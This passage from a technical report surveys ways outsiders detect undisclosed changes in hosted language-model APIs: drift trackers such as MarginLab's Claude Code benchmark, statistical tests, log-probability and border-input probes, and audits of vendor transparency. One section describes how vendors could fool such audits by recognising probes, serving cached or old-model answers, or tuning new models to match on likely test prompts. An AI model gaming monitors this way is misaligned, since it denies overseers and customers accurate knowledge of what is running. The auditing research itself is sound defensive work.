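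Most of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to reason step by step. When Chen and colleagues asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Adding the instruction raised the March score to 84.0% but made no difference in June, when GPT-4's replies left out the reasoning and averaged about four characters. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability, but their article gives no prompt that restored the March score on primes.

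A customer who kept the old prompt would have got worse answers either way. Scaffolds are especially vulnerable to such changes because they need the model's output in a fixed format. Chen and colleagues tested one agent task, answering questions by searching Wikipedia, and GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but phrased it in a way the scaffold could not read. A tester who saw only the two scores might have concluded that GPT-4 had become much better at research.

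*ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's performance month by month. On a test of recognising emotions in text, ChatGPT's score rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July and was back at 25.10% in September. A comparison of only June and September would have missed the July rise.

Later studies have found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper criticises this work and the 2023 studies for not stating the smallest change they could detect. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this in their opinion survey by comparing two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5. The runs disagreed on 2.8%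 of questions in March and 7.0% in June, whereas the model changed 27% of its opinions between March and June.

### A daily test of Claude Code

MarginLab, which says it has no ties to the major model developers, runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro. In each task, the agent must change a piece of software so that it passes new tests without breaking what already works. MarginLab started the tracker in response to Anthropic's report on the faults of August 2025. It runs Claude Code's own command-line app without adding a scaffold, and chose tasks whose solutions were less likely to be in the training data. It also records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls, which may show that the agent is using more resources to get the same score.

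MarginLab treats each attempt as an independent event with a fixed chance of success and calculates how far the pass rate must move for the change to be statistically significant. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds as 13.8 percentage points for one day (50 attempts), 4.8 for a week (350) and 2.3 for four weeks (1,400).

In late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. In a Hacker News thread about the drop, reproduced on the site frontpage, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the scaffold on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. He did not say what the fault did or how much it affected results.

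That fault alone probably does not explain the decline. One reader noted that the tracker's graph began on 8 January. If the monthly figure covered the 22 days to 29 January, and the fault affected three of them, the pass rate on those three days would have had to fall by about 29 points to lower the average by four points.

The drop itself may also have been less certain than it looked. Another reader objected that MarginLab appeared to treat the earlier pass rate as exact, although it was also an estimate. With 1,100 attempts and a pass rate near 56%, the 95% margin is 2.9 points if the baseline is known exactly, so a four-point drop would be significant. If the baseline is estimated from another 1,100 attempts, the margin is 4.1 points and the same drop would fall just short of significance.

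According to the description qwesr123 quotes in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab always installs the latest release of Claude Code and uses the strongest current model. The model was Opus 4.5 in January and later Opus 4.6. The tracker therefore measures the product a customer with automatic updates would have, rather than any one version. A programmer posting as antirez suggested also running the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 to help find the cause of a drop. If Anthropic were secretly substituting Sonnet at busy times, he argued, the score should fall sharply to Sonnet's level for a while and then recover.

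A co-author of SWE-bench advised MarginLab to use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. Spreading the runs over the day could also show whether quality falls at busy hours, as some users suspect. But MarginLab's operator estimated that even 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, and used a $200-a-month subscription instead. At the same cost per task, the co-author's plan would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

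A subscription's usage limits can also disrupt repeated tests. *Did They Nerf Claude?*, a second tracker, tests Claude on 50 difficult science questions twice a day through Claude Code. Its maintainer removed 21 runs because the account had reached its weekly usage limit or some requests had failed, and six more because they used 200 questions instead of 50.

Faulty tasks can make a tracker less sensitive. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Its automated analysis flagged 200 as broken, and human reviewers identified 249. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, the agent fails it before and after any change. If 27% of a tracker's tasks were like this, a four-point drop on the working tasks would appear as a 2.9-point drop overall. MarginLab selected its tasks, so its share of broken ones may be lower.

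### How long a small drop takes to detect

Suppose Claude Code normally passes 56% of attempts and an update lowers this to 53% for four days, as long as the word limits of April 2026 lasted. The tracker makes 200 attempts in that time, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200) = 0.069, or about 7 points

The three-point drop is well inside the margin, and the tracker would have only about a 14% chance of flagging it. By the same reasoning as in the sample-size formula for repeated runs, an 80% chance requires

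(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.56 × 0.44 / 0.03² ≈ 2,150 attempts

which takes 43 days. If the tester has to estimate the 56% as well, the comparison needs about 86 days before the update and 86 days after it.

| Days | Attempts | 95% margin | Drop with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13.8 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 200 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 7 | 350 | 5.2 points | 7.4 points |
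| 28 | 1,400 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 43 | 2,150 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

The margins for 350 and 1,400 attempts are slightly wider than the ones MarginLab published.

These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeating the same 50 tasks reduces the noise, because an agent passes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, compared with the 2.1 expected under those assumptions. With the same ratio here, the 43 days would fall to about 22. But a busy server can make many attempts fail on the same day. A correlation of 0.02 between attempts made on one day would roughly double the variance and raise the 43 days to about 85.

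A drop on one evaluation may not appear on another. Limits on how much Claude writes between tool calls might lower scores on a test that grades explanations but not on one that grades finished code. During the complaints about Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, one user who had noticed a decline checked MarginLab's tracker and found its status was "nominal". The tracker may have been too insensitive, or the user's work may have differed from the tasks it runs. Tests for any change in a model's output need far fewer requests, but they do not measure whether the agent still does its job.

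### Finding the tasks that changed

An average score can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those answers would have changed between two runs of the same version, so a tester needs a way to separate that variation from differences between the versions.

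In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) borrowed a method that clinical psychology researchers use to decide whether an individual patient has improved. He gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to an older and a newer version of each of two small open models, Llama and Qwen, which he ran on his own computer. Each version answered every question ten times. For each question, he divided the change in the share of correct answers by an estimate of its measurement error, and counted the change as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below -1.96.

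Qwen's overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%. Underneath, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse, while 72% showed no reliable change. The new version did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded because of the higher average could have been disappointed. (The paper gives conflicting counts of changed questions for Llama.)

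The method probably counts some noise as change. Cacioli used one estimate of error for all questions, and for Qwen it was so small that a difference of two correct answers out of ten counted as reliable. If a model has a constant 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli reports finding even more change after adjusting the error for difficulty, but this does not remove the problem for questions of medium difficulty. His limit for chance, 299 questions in each direction, is what one would expect from 560 changes with random directions, so his check tests whether gains outnumbered losses, not how many of the changes were real.

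Noise cannot explain most of Qwen's changes. Among the questions classified as changed, the median shift was nine answers out of ten, and 84% shifted by at least four. These results come from multiple-choice questions given to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so agents might show a different pattern.

A daily tracker could apply the same idea. If an update breaks one of 50 tasks completely, the pass rate falls by at most two points, too small a drop to detect in four days. But if the agent had been passing that task 90% of the time, four failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 10,000 times. Across all 50 tasks, such a streak would occur by chance in at most about one in 200 four-day periods. Per-task scores can therefore reveal a short, narrow fault that the average hides, though they won't help if an update makes every task slightly harder.

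### False alarms from checking every day

A 95% threshold produces a false alarm in 5% of checks on an unchanged product. Over 30 independent daily checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. About half the alarms would be apparent improvements, but the chance of at least one false report of a decline is still 53%. People are also more likely to share a tracker's results when they show a drop, so readers may see mostly the alarms.

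One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 30 checks. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month at about 5% but widens the daily margin from 13.8 to about 22 points. Adding each day's results to a running total still produces too many false alarms if the tester applies the ordinary threshold at each check. The chance of a false alarm reaches about 14% after five equally spaced checks and 25% after twenty, and it approaches certainty if the checks never stop.

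Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. In a simple version, the tester compares the hypothesis that the pass rate is still 56% with the hypothesis that it has fallen to 53%. The tester starts with a ratio of 1. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.53/0.56, or about 0.946, because successes are slightly less likely after a drop. Each failure multiplies it by 0.47/0.44, or about 1.068. The tester reports a decline when the ratio reaches 20. If nothing has changed and the attempts are independent, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the tester checks.

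If the pass rate is 53% from the first day, this test takes about 33 days on average to raise the alarm. It takes longer if the drop comes later, because the ratio shrinks while the product is working normally. A common variant resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that earlier good results don't delay the alarm. This variant will eventually give a false alarm, and the tester chooses the threshold according to how many months should normally pass between false alarms.

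Sequential tests control false alarms but cannot make up for a lack of data. After four days at 53%, the ratio would typically have risen from 1 to only about 1.4.

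## Statistical tests that detect a changed model from outside

A daily benchmark can take weeks to reveal a small drop in performance. A tester who only wants to know whether the model behind an endpoint has changed can find out much faster by sending the same short prompts at two different times and comparing the outputs, without grading them.

### Comparing old outputs with new ones

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses two-sample tests to detect changes in language models. Let P be the distribution of an endpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts when the tester first sampled it, and Q the distribution of its answers now. The tester has only samples from P and Q, and uses them to test the null hypothesis that P = Q. If the model's weights are published, the tester can also sample P from their own copy, to check whether a host serves the model it advertises.

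The tester can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of a change when P = Q, and the tester fixes its probability, α, in advance, usually at 5% or 1%. A missed change is a failure to report a change when P and Q differ. The test's power is its probability of catching a given change, which grows with the size of the change and the number of samples. An α of 5% is far too high for large-scale monitoring, because someone who checked 189 endpoints every hour would get about 227 false alarms a day.

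Text is hard to compare because there are so many possible answers. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so a 50-token answer can take about 10²⁵⁵ forms, and two samples of answers may have none in common even if the model hasn't changed. The methods below therefore reduce the two samples to one number that measures how much they differ.

A permutation test then shows how large that number would be by chance. The tester pools the old and new outputs, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the number and repeats this many times. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are meaningless, so the real split should look like the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a number at least as large as the real split does. The tester reports a change if the p-value is below α.

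### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues' test needs nothing but text. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts at both times and compares the answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which they have the same token. "The museum opened in 1921" and "The museum closed in 1921" match in four of five positions, if each word is one token. The distance between the samples is

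average match among old answers + average match among new answers − 2 × average match between old and new

Suppose two old answers match at 30% of positions on average, two new answers also match at 30%, and an old and a new answer match at 24%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

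In simulations, the prompts asked the model to continue random snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. With ten answers per prompt and an α of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect reduced numerical precision and watermarking. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could usually detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were not.

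Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, comparing four Llama models with the weights Meta published. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. They flagged eleven: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon Bedrock, two of four at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Some differed greatly. For example, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

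Every endpoint at Azure, Anyscale, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses. Together AI had told customers that it quantised models (stored their weights at lower precision), so either the audited endpoints ran at full precision or the test missed the difference.

Each audit cost less than a dollar. That is cheap for a one-off check, but hourly checks of hundreds of endpoints would be expensive.

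### Log-probability tracking

A tester who sees only a model's text sees the result of one random draw for each token. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, for the most likely tokens. A token with a probability of 61%, for example, has a log-probability of about −0.5. With these values, the tester doesn't have to estimate the probabilities from repeated draws, and so needs far fewer responses to detect a change.

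Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. The log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, mostly because of batching and differences in hardware, so the method compares averages:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here aᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the old responses, bᵢ is its average in the new ones, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared in either set. An API returns only the top 5 to 20 candidates, so a token may be missing from some responses. For a missing token, the method uses the lowest log-probability returned in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.

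As an example, take four old and four new responses with two candidate tokens:

| Token | Old responses | Mean | New responses | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.61, −0.61 | −0.60 |
| "I" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.04, −1.06, −1.02, −1.04 | −1.04 |

The means differ by 0.10 and 0.16, so S = 0.13. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Swapping the first old response with the first new one cuts S to 0.065, and only the real split and its mirror image reach 0.13. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, and a tester with an α of 5% would report a change. The probability of "The" has fallen from about 61% to 55%. A tester who saw only the tokens would need about 1,100 responses on each side for an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

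To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark. They made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. The table compares log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a quiz of 100 algebra questions. The AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher distance than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

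| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clear advantage of log-probability tracking over the quiz is its lower cost. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test in the table used ten responses per prompt on each side, so at that rate a tester would need ten hours to collect the new responses.

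Model Equality Testing does badly here because many of the changes are tiny. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted some of a model's weights, this test detected the change reliably only once half the weights were gone. The quiz was reliable once a sixteenth were gone, and log-probability tracking once a thousandth or less were gone. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

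### Hourly checks of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers every hour for over four months in 2025. They compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them and used a much stricter rule than in the laboratory, counting a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that a typical candidate token became about 2.7 times more or less likely, so this rule would have missed the shift in the small example above.

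Even so, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The fourth column adds up the time for which they tracked each provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
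| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

On average, each endpoint had one large change every 14 months. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, but most of the endpoints probably served such models. The real number of changes is unknown because nobody outside the companies can say which alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

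The lack of changes at OpenAI is probably not due to chance. At the average rate, its endpoints would have had about six changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. The lack of changes at Hyperbolic is much weaker evidence, since only one or two would have been expected in 1.8 endpoint-years. GPT-4o changed at least once on Azure, while the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` showed no change at OpenAI in roughly the same months. The Azure endpoint may have been an alias that moved to another snapshot.

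OpenAI's own metadata suggests much more frequent changes. Its API can attach a code called `system_fingerprint` to each response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months. No name kept a stable code, not even the dated snapshots. The two studies may have covered different models and dates, but both results make sense if OpenAI often alters its servers in ways that barely affect the output. In that case, a tester who treated every new code as a new model would raise many false alarms.

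### Border-input tracking

In the log-probability study, only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from the text alone. The method looks for border inputs, prompts after which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

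These prompts are so sensitive because of the temperature formula. If one token's score is ahead of another's by d, the odds in its favour are exp(d / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01, which is far too little to matter in ordinary use. The table shows that token's probability before and after the update, first for a prompt where it was tied with another token, then for a prompt where it already led by 2 points.

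| Temperature | Tied, before | Tied, after | Clear leader, before | Clear leader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the update is practically invisible on both prompts. At 0.001, the tied prompt goes from a coin toss to near certainty, while the other prompt gives the same answer as before. Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general. With two tokens, the squared ratio of signal to noise in one response is

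δ² × p × (1 − p) / T²

where δ is the shift in the gap between the scores and p is the probability of the first token. On a tied prompt, p(1 − p) stays at a quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. On any other prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks even faster than T² does, and the ratio falls to zero.

Exact ties are common in practice, although they would almost never occur if scores could take any value. They arise partly because computers round the scores and partly because a hosted model's scores fluctuate from request to request. This fluctuation makes a tied prompt give different answers even at temperature 0, which helps here but is a nuisance for most tests.

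To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then picks five of these prompts and sends each one 50 times to record how often each answer occurs. Later, the tester sends each of the five to the endpoint three more times to check whether it has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues average over several prompts to limit false alarms. A test that used one prompt and reported a change whenever an answer from the first stage failed to appear in the second would give far too many, because three draws from an unchanged prompt with two equally likely answers all agree a quarter of the time. Five such prompts would all give false alarms only once in 1,024 checks, if they are independent. To score each prompt, Chauvin and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares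 of each answer and halve the total. A prompt that goes from 50–50 to a single answer scores 0.5.

On TinyChange, this time with nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 in that comparison, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year.

### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

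Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints, and with 2,000, on 76%. Including endpoints that work only if the model reasons first, which uses extra tokens, raised the figure to 78%. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hide the reasoning and, with it, the first token.

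These endpoints were cheap, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens. Chauvin and colleagues also left out any endpoint that counted a one-letter prompt as more than ten tokens, which would tend to exclude those with a hidden system prompt. The 73% to 78% may therefore not apply to the expensive models inside commercial agents.

A separate trial tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To filter out brief disturbances, changes were counted only if the endpoint stayed on one side of the threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. One detected change matched an entry in Together AI's change log for 29 January 2026, when the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a larger model. Two others, for a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came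 close to when Together had replaced the same model, so those hosts may have made a similar switch.

Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints and had different rules for counting a change, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more frequent.

### Providers who mix models

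The rank-based uniformity test is meant to detect a provider that saves money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues send each of 100 ordinary user prompts once to the API and 100 times to their own copy of the model. They score each answer by how low its tokens tend to fall in the copy's ranking of likely next tokens, then rank the API's answer among the copy's 100 by score. If the models are the same, the resulting 100 ranks, one per prompt, spread evenly from lowest to highest. Clustering anywhere in that range suggests that another model wrote some of the answers.

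Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every possible share of substituted answers, from none to all. For three models with 4-bit substitutes, the average was 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for Gao and colleagues' test. With 8-bit substitutes, neither test's average exceeded 0.16. Substitution is even harder to detect when it affects very few requests. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 diverted 0.8% of requests at first, so a sample of 100 requests would have contained fewer than one diverted request on average.

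On a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm every time because the host dropped the space at the start of each answer. This moved every character one place to the left and disrupted the test's position-by-position comparison. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%. Their own rank-based test avoided this mistake, but it requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on Claude or most of OpenAI's models.

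### From a changed output to a cause

An alarm from any of these tests means only that the outputs have changed. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours. It converts the answers into vectors, compares them with a baseline and adds up the evidence from successive checks, as a sequential test does. In trials on their own server, it detected a new model, lower precision and different serving software at the first check after each change, but took 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

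In December 2025, the monitor raised an alarm for a model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched hardware providers. A tester could easily have mistaken the hardware change for a model update. In November, nearly every check of Kimi K2 at DeepInfra set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, set off none. DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours, and Leshin and colleagues note that a host that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware may look permanently unstable.

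An alarm also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. Gao and colleagues found that their distance between endpoints accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a set of coding problems (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but about equally bad, because they failed in different ways. The most sensitive tests are the least informative about whether a model improved. Log-probability tracking, for example, can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would hardly ever change how many tasks an agent completes.

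### Probing through a scaffold

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, measured how strongly extra instructions, such as those a scaffold adds, can disturb a test. Their method works on closed models and needs only text. It sends five prompts 50 times each, asking the model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt. In trials on four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, it distinguished the genuine model from 15 substitutes with more than 99.5% accuracy. Each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048.

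They then kept the same model but changed its instructions or settings. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but the other three models often failed. When the system prompt asked for direct answers, lowercase text or JSON, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit when given a persona or a long background text. But Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash passed every audit under a few of the largest changes, so a test can miss a substantial rewrite of the prompt.

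A tester who typed these probes into a coding agent could therefore mistake a routine app update for a new model. Many of the probes would not work, because the app may not let testers set the temperature, request a single token or see log-probabilities.

Sending the probes straight to the API avoids the scaffold but also misses any change to it. API probes would have missed all three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. First-token tests can also miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as a vendor making the model stop sooner at busy times. Probes sent just before and after a benchmark run still help narrow down the causes. If they find no change but the agent's score falls, the scaffold or the test environment becomes a more likely explanation, provided the product uses the same endpoint.

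### Vendors who recognise the probes

A vendor could easily spot a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour and route those requests to the old model or answer them from a cache. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler method, in which a vendor tunes a new version to match the old one on the prompts that testers are likely to use. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing such things would damage a vendor's reputation more than being caught making an undisclosed update. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts, which are harder to recognise, but they did not try their test against a vendor who knew exactly how it worked.

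Vendors can also block probes without targeting them. On 24 September 2025, OpenRouter requests for GPT-4.1 models began to require at least 16 tokens of output, though requests to OpenAI's own API did not. Whatever the reason, one-token probes of those models through OpenRouter stopped working within the hour.

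## Whether published evaluations can be tied to the product being served

The statistical tests above can show that a model has changed since a tester last probed it, but usually not whether it is the model the vendor evaluated before release. Vendors publish reports of their models' results on safety tests and benchmarks, and buyers and regulators use these reports as evidence about the product on sale. That makes sense only if someone can trace a report to the system now answering requests. Several groups of researchers have searched vendors' public documents for this link, and another group tried to re-run published studies.

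### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026, covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). The 29 questions for the model companies are about version names, change logs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four separate questions apply to the hosts.

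One rater answered all the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, collecting more than 270 pieces of evidence. If a page had changed, the rater looked for older copies in the Internet Archive. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies independently. Wherever every company scored zero, Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

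The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere had 22 but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
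| A change log | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Change-log entries on altered behaviour in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| An evaluation that identifies the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to match a response to the evaluation of the system behind it | 0 of 9 |
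| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The fifth row gives two numbers because Abraham and Bucknall write in the same sentence that four companies document such changes and that the score is three out of nine. They also give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, but later note that Anthropic treats it as a fixed snapshot.

Anthropic partly identifies the snapshot it tested. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's tests and risks, that it evaluated the final released snapshot. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. These figures are useful for judging the worst case, but they do not describe the model that customers use.

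The zero for matching a response to an evaluation depends on how strictly the question is read. In the scoring guide, the question is whether an outsider can use public information to connect a model in the API to a published evaluation. Anthropic would have a fair case for a point on that basis, since it gives Opus 4.7 a fixed name and reports having tested the released snapshot. But in their analysis, Abraham and Bucknall require a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifier settings behind a response are the ones the vendor evaluated. An outsider can't verify this from the model name returned by the API, because the vendor supplies it. All nine companies fail this stricter test, so Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain of custody at any of them.

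Testers who use a chatbot get even less information. Seven of the nine companies run one, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses. Abraham and Bucknall did not count a family name such as "GPT-5" as disclosure. Only Mistral includes changes to its chatbot in its change log for developers.

### From the GPT-5 system card to the API

OpenAI documented GPT-5 in more detail than most companies document their models. An auditor might want to know whether the safety scores in the 40-page GPT-5 system card apply to the model customers get through the API.

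In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. These are names for product lines, and the snapshots behind them can change. The API offers a dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, from the month of GPT-5's release. The date suggests a connection, but OpenAI does not state in the system card which dated snapshot produced the scores.

The auditor then looks for the content rules that applied during the tests. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service rather than a particular version, so the auditor cannot tell which revision applied to the tested models or whether it still applies. The last option is to repeat the tests and compare the results, but OpenAI's terms restrict some benchmarking for competing systems.

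OpenAI published scores by category for several variants of the model, so it had clearly done the testing. It could have closed the first gap by adding the dated names to the system card. An auditor would then have known which snapshot to test, although the names would not have proved that the API was serving those snapshots.

### Ten releases behind one name

A customer who requested `deepseek-chat` in May 2024 and again in December 2025 got different models. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name over those nineteen months.

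DeepSeek's own notices record some of the changes in what its model names referred to. In 2024, the company moved both `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` to a single new model, V2.5, and kept the two names so that customers' software would keep working. When it released V3.1, it assigned `deepseek-chat` to the new model's non-thinking mode and `deepseek-reasoner` to its thinking mode. By 24 April 2026 both names pointed to V4-Flash, and DeepSeek (2026) announced that they would stop working on 24 July.

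Some updates changed test scores substantially. In its *Change Log* (2024) entry for 28 June 2024, DeepSeek reported a rise from 55.02% to 71.02% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Two weeks earlier, the company had moved `deepseek-coder` to a new model without changing the name.

DeepSeek announced these moves, so a tester who recorded the model name and the test date can look up which model answered. A score published for `deepseek-chat` without a date could belong to any of the ten releases. Nobody can repeat the test under that name now, but DeepSeek has published the weights of several of its models, so a tester may be able to run an old one elsewhere.

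DeepSeek's app has also differed from its API. When the company upgraded V4-Flash to a version labelled 0731, it changed only the API, not the models in its app or on its website. The app had built-in web search and file input, but the company did not open them to API customers until 13 November 2026, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). Before then, anyone who used the API to test how well the app answers questions about current events would have tested a model without the app's search tool.

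### The same model at different hosts

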